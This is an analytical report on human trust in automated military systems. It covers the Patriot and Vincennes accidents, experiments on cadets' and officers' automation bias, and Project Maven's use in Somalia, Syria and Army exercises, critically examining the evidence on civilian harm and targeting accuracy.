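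Ding (2024), in the *Texas National Security Review*, instead argues that senior procurement officials and contractors shaped the risk in both services through their choices about software development. He points to a wide gap between Patriot's Army users and the companies that wrote its code. This explanation fits the over-broad missile criteria, which no crew could have corrected at the console, but it fits the standby order less well because commanders improvised that order during the war.

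Patriot's history is probably better evidence for the influence of doctrine than the contrast with Aegis, because the basic system stayed the same while the orders changed. While the automatic mode was discouraged, engagement was left to the operator. After 1991 the Army favoured the automatic mode, but even then the mode setting was not decisive. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the shot in semi-automatic mode, which agrees with the British account of the Tornado but not with Hawley's account of the F/A-18. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its mode setting.

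After a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They did not launch again during the campaign, but no more Iraqi missiles came, so the stricter rule was never tested against one. Hawley thinks the procedure would often have been too slow to stop a missile.

### Iran Air Flight 655

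On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

This accident is usually presented as the opposite of the Patriot cases, with a crew that trusted its machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses it as an example of algorithm aversion, stating that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the output. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports only part of that account. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote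 in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The system did get the flight data right, recording that the aircraft was climbing.

The crew's first error was trusting a misleading IFF reading. A sailor interrogated the aircraft and read a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left the equipment's range setting on the airfield, and it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The code never appeared again, but the crew had already entered the track as an F-14. Other facts seemed to support that label: the flight was late, it was a few miles off the centre of its air corridor, and it answered none of the ship's radio warnings.

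Then a petty officer began reporting over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, though his own console would have shown it climbing. Medical officers who examined the crew's behaviour suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are certain of a story misread evidence that contradicts it. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the reports on without looking at his console. He told investigators that he had reacted to people he had worked with and thought reliable, and that data meant nothing to him at that point. The captain had less than a minute for his final decision. He was watching the gunboats, and the large screens he used could not show altitude in real time.

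Within a few minutes, the crew gave too much weight to one false reading and none to a correct one from the same system, so they hardly considered the correct output and overruled it. Only the adviser's remark about data comes close to algorithm aversion, and even then he was trusting his colleagues more than he was rejecting the screen. Telling the crew beforehand to trust Aegis more would also have strengthened their belief that the aircraft was an F-14.

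The case also weakens the idea that a larger crew is itself a safeguard. Several people believed the aircraft was descending, but investigators couldn't establish that they had reached this belief independently. The captain had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and left an inexperienced one in the officer's normal post, which removed a second check.

The senior reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mistake mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was, since an unidentified aircraft was closing on the ship in the middle of a battle. Their evidence was incomplete because they had neither the wreckage nor the flight recorder.

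The captain's orders also favoured firing. After an Iraqi jet hit the USS *Stark* in 1987, the government revised the rules of engagement to stress that captains need not wait to be shot at and had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships. Intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Crowe concluded that the captain "did what his nation expected of him". No one was disciplined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and the Pentagon promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

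### What changed, and what carries over to targeting

The Army changed Patriot after 2003. Hawley credits it above all with accepting that the system can be wrong. Instructors now teach trainees to question a classification, training includes incidents like those of 2003, and the chain of command oversees engagement decisions more closely. But when he wrote in January 2017, courses were not much longer than before, soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and operational tests still produced the same kinds of mistakes when events departed from the script. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot launches. Hawley does not want people controlling every step, because a large missile salvo would overwhelm them.

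Some of this applies to software that proposes ground targets. An analyst who checks a suggested target against the data that produced it repeats the mistake of the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado. As on the *Vincennes*, a staff that has heard all week about an imminent attack may read an ambiguous picture as an attack, with or without software support. The training Hawley recommends, with hard cases and false alarms, would suit analysts too.

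But air defence differs greatly from the targeting work that analysts do. A Patriot crew that hesitates over a real missile may die within a minute, whereas an analyst who rejects a warehouse usually loses one target and can look again the next day. When analysts have only seconds to decide, it is often because of a quota or schedule, which a headquarters can change. The British board could also read Patriot's classification criteria and find them too broad, but a learned model contains no such list.

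Mistakes in air defence are also easier to discover than mistakes in choosing ground targets. When a coalition aircraft failed to return, two governments investigated and exchanged evidence, and they had a wreck and recorded data to examine. If a strike hits a wrongly chosen warehouse in enemy territory, no aircrew is missing and there may be no inquiry.

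## Experiments on whether soldiers trust algorithmic advice

The Patriot and *Vincennes* accidents involved faulty equipment, rushed decisions and particular orders, so it is hard to say how much the crews' attitude to the machine contributed. An experiment can isolate that attitude because the researcher decides when the advice is right, gives it to many people under the same conditions and counts how often they follow it.

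In the most direct test on military users, participants identify aircraft. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, designed the task with Lauren Kahn. Participants learn to tell a friendly aeroplane from an enemy one by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practise on five pictures without a time limit, with feedback after each one. They then see ten more pictures, with seven or ten seconds to answer. The first five of these show only part of the aircraft, and the last five are missing one of the three features.

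After each first answer, a supposed team member recommends "friendly" or "enemy", and participants can keep or change their answer. They are told that this adviser is either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that it has either "undergone extensive testing and training" or is still being tested. In one of the nine versions of a round, participants get no advice. The researchers decide at random whether the advice is right, so it is wrong about half the time, even when the adviser is described as extensively tested.

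### Cadets against the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave this task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where one of the three researchers, Laura Resnick Samotin, works. The director of a compulsory international relations course had emailed 529 students and offered a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points to those who finished. For comparison, the researchers used 702 respondents from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under who had attended university.

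The researchers counted errors only in the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the right answer from the picture. Cadets gave up their own answer for wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Because those totals include trials in which the advice was right, the researchers also ran a regression, a statistical comparison that holds other measured differences constant, on the 870 trials with wrong advice. It predicts that cadets follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time (margin of error 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). These ranges do not overlap, although the cadets' figure depends on about 20 mistakes.

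Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the screen described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing. They changed it about as often for an AI adviser (6.5%) as for a human one (6.1%). The young civilians changed their answers more often, and neither description had a statistically significant effect on them. The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, presumably because they count switches differently.

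Kahn and colleagues connect the cadets' responses with West Point's aim of teaching "justified confidence", meaning expectations that match a system's real accuracy. But the adviser labelled well-tested in this experiment was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets were responding to the label. Relying on the label is sensible for a volunteer with no other information, but in an operations centre it may come from the vendor or from the headquarters that bought the tool.

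Cadets were more likely than civilians to see many beneficial uses for AI, but also more likely to think it dangerous. The share of civilians who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans was 26.6 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed. Among cadets, the share who disagreed was larger by 6.9 points.

### The 45% who supposedly rejected good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. By their count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice. A calculation not included in the paper shows that its published counts don't support this conclusion.

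The paper's totals appear to include every easier round with AI advice, although it says the researchers kept only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine versions of a round involved AI advice, so about 524 of their 1,180 trials would have included it. The paper reports 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, against a reported 1,592. Keeping only the rounds with contradictory advice would have left about half as many.

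| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice (reported) | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which the advice was right (about half) | 258 | 796 |
| Rounds counted as "algorithm aversion" (reported) | 229 | 718 |
| First answer already right, if people did as well as in practice (77% and 52%) | 199 | 414 |
| Rounds left that could be real rejections | 30 | 304 |

The rejection counts for both cadets and the public must include many people who gave the right answer, heard the AI agree and kept it. If all 229 cadet cases were real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in at least 229 of 258 rounds. For the public, the figure would be 718 of 796. Both are about nine in ten, whereas guessing between the two options would be wrong about half the time, and the cadets had been right 77% of the time in practice.

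The last two rows of the table are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, and participants may have improved as they went on or done worse under time pressure. The measure is flawed regardless of those rows. A participant who never changed an answer would score about 50% for algorithm aversion, however much she trusted AI, so a result of 45% mainly shows that few people changed their answers. It is unknown how many participants distrusted good advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

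The same kind of counting affects the result on automation bias, but there it probably understates how much better the cadets did than the public. Some participants who received wrong advice had already chosen the wrong answer, so the advice could not mislead them. If the cadets kept the advantage they had in practice, fewer of them were in that position. They would then have had more opportunities to be misled than the public, and they still made fewer errors.

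### Why the cadets did better

The researchers think education is the likely reason, though they say they cannot prove it. Their theory comes from the earlier survey of the public in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024). That survey tested the prediction that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot judge it about right.

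One experiment tested how often people change their answers after AI advice. It sampled 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain, although the Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers. An index combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. Participants who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

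This is weaker evidence of automation bias than the paper's title suggests. The study counted any change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the curve measures reliance, which is desirable when the advice is right. Another result bears more directly on good judgement. Among people with little confidence in their own ability, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. However, few people were at the top of the AI background scale, and only 25 of 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly.

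Cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly revised version of the index, against 0.25 for the young civilians, and Kahn and colleagues place them further along the curve, towards good judgement. The raw averages support this, since reliance peaks at an index score of about 0.2, but the published coefficients of the fitted model imply a peak at about 0.42, almost exactly the average cadet's score. More importantly, AI background had no detectable effect in the regression on wrong advice after controlling for whether someone was a cadet. West Point may teach something the index doesn't measure, or the difference between cadets and civilians may have little to do with AI.

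The cadets may simply have been better at recognising aeroplanes. The young civilians were right 52% of the time in practice, with no time limit and a full view of the aircraft, so many of them were probably guessing. It is reasonable for someone who is guessing to follow an adviser with "extensive testing", and it would be harsh to call that automation bias. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude measure of skill. The cadets may also have concentrated harder than members of a polling panel because their course director had sent them the survey.

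The samples also differ in date, with the public taking part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI and that the average person's understanding of it has probably changed little, though they accept that some of the cadets' higher scores on the AI measures reflect the later date. The cadet sample was 72% male, against 43% of the public sample, and the public sample came from nine countries. A better-controlled test would give AI training to a random half of a cadet class and compare the two halves.

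Even if training explains the whole gap, few soldiers have had that training. Horowitz called it "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thought it showed the way forward (Defense One, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

### From ten pictures to a shift at a screen

The task tests only what psychologists call errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. It could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, since participants who received no advice had no opportunity to change their answer. In targeting, an analyst makes this error when she never looks at a building because the program scored it just below the acceptance threshold.

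Every participant in the easier rounds could also check the advice, because the picture and the recognition guide were independent of the adviser and seven to ten seconds were enough to use them. An analyst looking at a score for a person's likely membership of an armed group may have no comparable evidence. The five harder rounds, with one feature missing, are closer to her position, but the researchers left them out of the error counts because nobody could confirm the right answer. The cadets' low error rate is therefore weak evidence of how people perform when they cannot check the advice.

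The adviser's poor record matters too. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, cites research suggesting that systems that fail more often are typically safer because people watch them more closely. An analyst who has seen a program get two hundred targets right in a row has a reason to stop checking. Ten rounds with an adviser who is wrong half the time, and no feedback after practice, cannot produce that habit. This suggests that the survey understates the danger from a good system in daily use, though it may overstate the danger from one that often fails visibly.

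The cadets were also between 21 and 26 years old and had not yet served as officers. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with sergeants, members of other services, and officers in mid-career or later, whose age and habits might make them either more or less prone to the same errors.

### What officers say about trust

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, ran a different kind of experiment with older officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports his October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for senior command. He used a conjoint design, in which respondents rate descriptions whose features the researcher varies at random to estimate the effect of each feature separately. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new military AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary.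 The descriptions differed in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian casualties and regulation. Respondents rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range from 0 to 1.

Expected civilian deaths affected the ratings most. Trust was 0.31 lower when a description gave the highest number of deaths than when it gave the lowest, zero to two. The greatest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system that shares control with a person. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. Knowing that an adversary also used the technology made no clear difference.

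Several officers explained their ratings by comparing lives lost with lives saved. One was willing to accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Another wanted precision above 95% from a strike system with no accountable human. Targeting programs seldom come with a precision figure for the people and places they will be used on, so an officer may be unable to apply this standard.

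Lushenko argues that his results contradict earlier claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results show that officers don't say they trust machines blindly. But people often show automation bias without noticing it, so ratings given without time pressure may not reveal it. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the stress and lack of sleep of a crisis. He also presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, although the scenario described a technology used by Army forces. He suggests that sceptics rerun the survey with strategic scenarios.

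Lushenko describes the respondents as a convenience sample of nearly a hundred officers that doesn't represent the American military in *Trust but Verify*, a shorter account of the same survey published by the Modern War Institute. In November 2023 he put the questions to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at universities across the United States. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and they were more willing to accept a system that would misidentify more targets if it contributed most to the mission.

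That finding appears to conflict with the West Point result. The West Point cadets seemed cautious when they only had to name an aircraft, while Lushenko's cadets relaxed their standards when the description included a promise of success. The results may be compatible, since the groups had different training and the surveys used different methods. But the promise of success is the part of Lushenko's design that most resembles war, where commanders usually introduce a tool by saying how much it will help.

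*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, challenges the assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. Kahn and colleagues summarise the research as showing that cadets trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of its proper use and oversight. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Sparrow and the philosopher Adam Henschke, Lushenko said that cadets can be trained to trust an arrangement in which AI directs human soldiers, while senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because military leaders describe the technology as game-changing. Sparrow cautioned against deferring to the young on the subject, since people who grow up with a technology may be less critical of it than they should be.

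If Lushenko is right about senior officers, measures of trust will not predict use. An officer who thinks a program is unreliable can still, out of ambition, recommend that the service buy it and tell subordinates to work with it.

Evidence from other armed forces is more limited. Lushenko cites a 2025 study of senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College, who weighed much the same factors as the Americans he studied when considering AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions. He also mentions surveys of Australian and South Korean soldiers, which he considers more descriptive than experimental. These studies all measured attitudes. The participants in the American experiments were cadets, war college students and members of the public, none of whom was selecting targets as part of their job at the time.

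### When the order is the problem

Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard operating procedures require staff to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the results can be harmful even when no individual is biased. The cause would then be a decision made high up in the organisation. An experiment in which each person freely accepts or rejects the advice cannot detect this, even with a better sample, because it leaves out the procedure.

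Even a cadet who rejected every piece of wrong advice in the study would approve many wrong targets if her commanders later told her to approve every nomination scoring above 0.8 unless she could disprove it within twenty seconds. Her results in the experiment would not have predicted this. The Army made a similar choice when it favored Patriot's automatic mode after 1991. A headquarters might even cite low rates of automation bias among its officers as a reason for allowing less time per target.

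Kahn and colleagues suggest testing the effect of such procedures in laboratory experiments with teams. One version could give two groups of officers the same pictures and advice, but tell one group that a superior expects quick approvals and wants a written reason for every rejection. Trust in the software would on average be the same in both groups, so any difference between them would come from the superior's instructions.

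## Project Maven in Somalia, Syria and the XVIII Airborne Corps

Unlike the participants in the experiments, the soldiers who used Project Maven were looking for real targets. Maven is the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System. The first users of Maven's software disconnected it in 2017, but a few years later an artillery officer was accepting its suggestions one after another. There was no control group. Outsiders know little about the programme because the Pentagon classifies its budget and has exempted it from freedom-of-information requests for years. Many of the details come from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who drew on hundreds of interviews. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, praises the book's neutrality but cautions that officials may sometimes have given her a curated view.

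### From drone video to a targeting platform

Project Maven began with a shortage of people to watch drone footage. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) reported that adding 1,000 intelligence analysts was not feasible. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, proposed using AI instead. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared in unclassified drone video. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of the year. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, none of the six founding members was an expert in AI, and their first task was to build partnerships with companies, universities and the drone analysts who would use the software.

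The algorithms had more difficulty with real footage than with the demonstration. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson said that experienced screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, but the algorithms could not, partly because an object might cover as few as three pixels. The original aim had been to tell men, women and children apart, but Microsoft, one of the contractors, at one point reduced its categories to people and vehicles. Labeling everyone "person" can help an analyst find people, but it does not help with the legal duty to distinguish fighters from civilians.

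Google left the project after more than 3,000 of its employees protested in 2018. The same year, Cukor began working with several organisations, including the data company Palantir, on a platform built specifically for Maven. Until then, soldiers had seen Maven's detections in whatever program they already used to watch drone video. Palantir's version became the Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the system highlights objects in images, passes a proposed target up the chain of command for approval, sends it to a unit that can fire, and can store the damage assessment afterwards. Detections carried more weight in the new system because they could start a strike request, rather than only mark an object on a video.

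### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017, just in time for Work's deadline. The United States had been fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab in Somalia for more than a decade, and developers had trained Maven's first models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars such as Afghanistan. Manson adds that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high".

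The special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. Later, with a contractor's help, they found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles. During one raid it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. But Kraus reports that more than half of its detections were wrong.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analyses what happened after Maven arrived. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, published it in November 2026, and the American news site The Intercept ran the same work as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the figures, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last row follows from them.

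| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 depend on a rise in harm per strike, which is less certain. One in seven of the earlier strikes is about nine, and one in five of the later ones is about 31. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would still produce a gap that large roughly a quarter of the time.

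The analysis lists other causes, chiefly a change in the rules before Maven began. According to The Intercept (2019), President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which lifted Obama-era rules requiring near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. The designation preceded Maven by about nine months, so the "before" column already includes that period under the looser rules.

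It would be better to divide the years into three periods: strict rules without Maven, loose rules without Maven, and loose rules with Maven. Amnesty International's counts allow a rough version of this comparison. It recorded 34 American strikes between the designation and the end of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined, and 47 in 2018, Maven's first full year in Somalia. Both rates are just under four a month. It recorded another 24 in the first two months of 2019. The pace rose after the rule change, stayed level when Maven arrived and tripled a year later. The jump in 2019 could reflect better software, since Maven's algorithms improved during 2018, or an undisclosed decision by commanders.

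Purkiss (2018), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, also found a surge in strikes that mostly predates Maven. She counted at least 161 in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number the year before.

The number of American strikes in Somalia seems to have followed the president's policy much more closely than the spread of Maven. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, an Arabic article that cites figures from the Guardian, gives 219 strikes during Trump's first term, 51 under Joe Biden and 190 since Trump returned to office. Strikes fell by three-quarters under Biden while Maven spread through the American military. The comparison is imperfect because American troops were away from Somalia for part of his term. We also cannot tell from these totals whether Maven made individual strikes more or less dangerous to civilians.

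The choice of baseline can reverse the answer to that question. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* gives older Airwars totals that include ground operations: at least 134 civilian deaths in 276 actions in Trump's first term (about 0.5 per action) and 59 in 67 actions under his two predecessors (about 0.9). By this comparison, actions became less deadly on average. Neither baseline is clearly right, since the older records are probably less complete and a few very deadly incidents can shift the average a lot.

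The civilian death counts are also disputed. Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, had acknowledged only two civilian deaths by early 2020, when Airwars put the number as much as 6,800 percent higher, according to The Intercept (2020). The command has since raised its figure to six. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump’s Secret War in Somalia* (2019) describes an alleged strike on the village of Illimey in early December 2017 that killed five civilians, according to witnesses and a local official. Africa Command released no strike record for that date. The alleged strike falls very close to the boundary between Airwars' two periods, and five deaths equal a fifth of its total for the earlier one.

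Other air forces were also bombing Somalia. A news story archived by News Sniffer cites a United Nations analysis of 74 airstrikes between January 2016 and October 2017 that counted 57 civilian casualties. The UN classed only 14 of the strikes as "US supported" and attributed 42 of the casualties to Kenyan forces, leaving at most 15 for American strikes. Airwars attributes at least 33 deaths and injuries to American strikes over nearly the same period. Some strikes that residents blamed on the United States may have been Kenyan.

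To separate Maven's effect from that of the rules, researchers would need to know which strikes used its output, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this. The special operators disconnected the software and later resumed using it. If the date they resumed were public, researchers could compare strikes before and after it, with the looser rules in force throughout. Comparing units in Somalia that used Maven with units that did not, in the same months, would also help.

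The analysis has better support for its other claim, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate in Somalia. Supporters had promised both. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but nothing in the published record from Somalia confirms this.

### The vehicle at Barisha

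The clearest public account of a Maven detection leading to a strike comes from Syria. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance aircraft and sensors were pointed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right arm of a third, named Barakat.

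Barakat told the US public radio network NPR that the three were friends on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results, so the men's status remains in dispute. Manson revealed Maven's part in the strike only in 2026, and Shabibi's account of that part relies on her book.

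According to the published account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, so any test of detection accuracy would count this as a success. In the middle of a dangerous raid, with reason to fear reinforcements, the commander had to judge who was inside. The software did not identify the men as fighters, but it drew his attention to the vehicle, which might otherwise have passed unnoticed. Even without the software, the helicopter crews might have seen the vehicle and fired. Nobody has published what checks the commander made.

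Maven's supporters see the same ability as a protection for civilians. In 2021, an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the project's team later wrote that they would have lived if the military had put AI on drone cameras sooner. A program that detects a person the screeners missed could stop a strike if the crew holds fire in response, but the commander at Barisha took the detection as a reason to attack.

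### How the XVIII Airborne Corps came to trust it

The XVIII Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice to crises abroad, began testing the Maven Smart System in August 2020. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), the first test did not go especially well, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting. Soldiers' opinions changed over the same years. Early on, one soldier said of AI for artillery, "This s--- don't work," according to Probasco, who interviewed participants and attended one exercise in 2023.

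The corps built up its use of the system through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised the whole targeting cycle, starting with simple simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, so soldiers could see within weeks if an improvement had failed. Engineers from the companies sat beside the soldiers, taught them the system, noted what frustrated them and went with them on deployments. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm had got worse as the weather changed, the developers reworked it with them.

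Patriot's crews had nothing like this, and Ding blamed part of that system's trouble on the distance between its users and its programmers. The corps' soldiers also learned when not to use the software, and Probasco found that operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. This is about as close to calibrated trust as anything in the public record on Maven. It came from experience with the software's failures, which the West Point cadets could not get from ten pictures without feedback. But engineers were presumably the main source of information for some soldiers about how well the software worked, and engineers who want their product to succeed are not neutral teachers.

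General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, protected the project and championed rapid experimentation, and his successor, General Chris Donahue, did the same. Kurilla judged the team by how efficiently it could process targets rather than by development milestones, which gave the developers freedom to change direction. This also made speed the measure of success. Probasco mentions no comparable measure for wrong identifications, although a contractor tested the software continuously.

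### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about these exercises is that 20 people in the corps' targeting cell did what had taken 2,000 in 2003. It comes from a 2024 paper in which Probasco wrote, more cautiously, that the corps had "demonstrated an ability to match the performance" of the cell that handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff. In 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco made the stronger claim that 20 people in 2022 "accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000 personnel".

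The two numbers count different groups. The 20 are the members of one cell and exclude the engineers, the satellite operators and the staff of the companies that supplied the algorithms (at least 21 companies and perhaps as many as 70). The 2,000 are all the staff who supported the 2003 cell. That cell also worked on air strikes during a war, while the corps concentrated on artillery in an exercise. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves describe planning air strikes as significantly more complex than the army's targeting cycle.

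Probasco's paper also does not define "performance". It explains how the corps and its contractors developed the system but omits operational details because the military still uses it. Readers cannot tell whether the corps matched the 2003 cell in the number of targets, the time per target or the share of correct identifications. The software plausibly saved a great deal of work, because soldiers previously had to collect images, ask permission and match weapons to targets by hand. There is no published evidence that 20 people with Maven make as few mistakes as the older staff did.

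Army leaders want units to go further and make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If the same 20 people made them, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, which is more than the quick check in the invented example but far less than the careful one.

### From sceptic to "accept"

Manson's book describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to support it. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the software had flagged them. Manson argues that the process is now so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

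His account does not show whether he clicked because of calibrated trust, automation bias or pressure from superiors who counted the targets he processed. It is also unclear what happened after a click, because other people normally review a candidate target before anyone fires. His account does show that he could not see the reasons for a suggestion, so any confidence he had came from the software's record and not from the evidence on the target.

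Donahue agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and told her that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". If the Pentagon adopted that description, the testing and training duties in Directive 3000.09 would apply to Maven, including the parts that only make recommendations.

The newest public accuracy figures for Maven appear to date from 2024, when Bloomberg News reported that soldiers in the corps identified objects correctly about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) still repeated the 60% figure in March 2026, many software versions later. Manson gives lower figures for the first generation of models, below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions and at times below 10%. Even a current percentage, like the vendor's 99.4% in the invented example, would be hard to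 use on its own because it does not separate the tanks that a program misses from the lorries that it calls tanks.

More recently, Manson told GZERO Media that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and 5,000 a day afterwards.

Kurilla later led Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and there Maven moved from exercises to publicly acknowledged strikes. On 2 February 2024, after a drone attack killed three American soldiers in Jordan, American aircraft hit more than 85 targets at seven sites in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg News that computer vision had helped find the targets. The command also used computer vision to locate rocket launchers in Yemen, as a review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy*,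 also mentions.

Moore said that people checked the results at every step. She also said that the command had tried software that proposed an order of attack and the best weapon for each target, but that the software often did worse than human planners. Central Command's staff were therefore willing to rely on the program to find a launcher, but much less willing to let it plan the attack. The command has not published how many of the 85 targets came from Maven, or how many of Maven's suggestions the analysts rejected.

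## How Israeli intelligence built and came to rely on the Gospel and Lavender

The Pentagon started Project Maven because it had more drone video than its analysts could watch. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had a different problem in Gaza, where its analysts could not find targets as fast as the air force could hit them.

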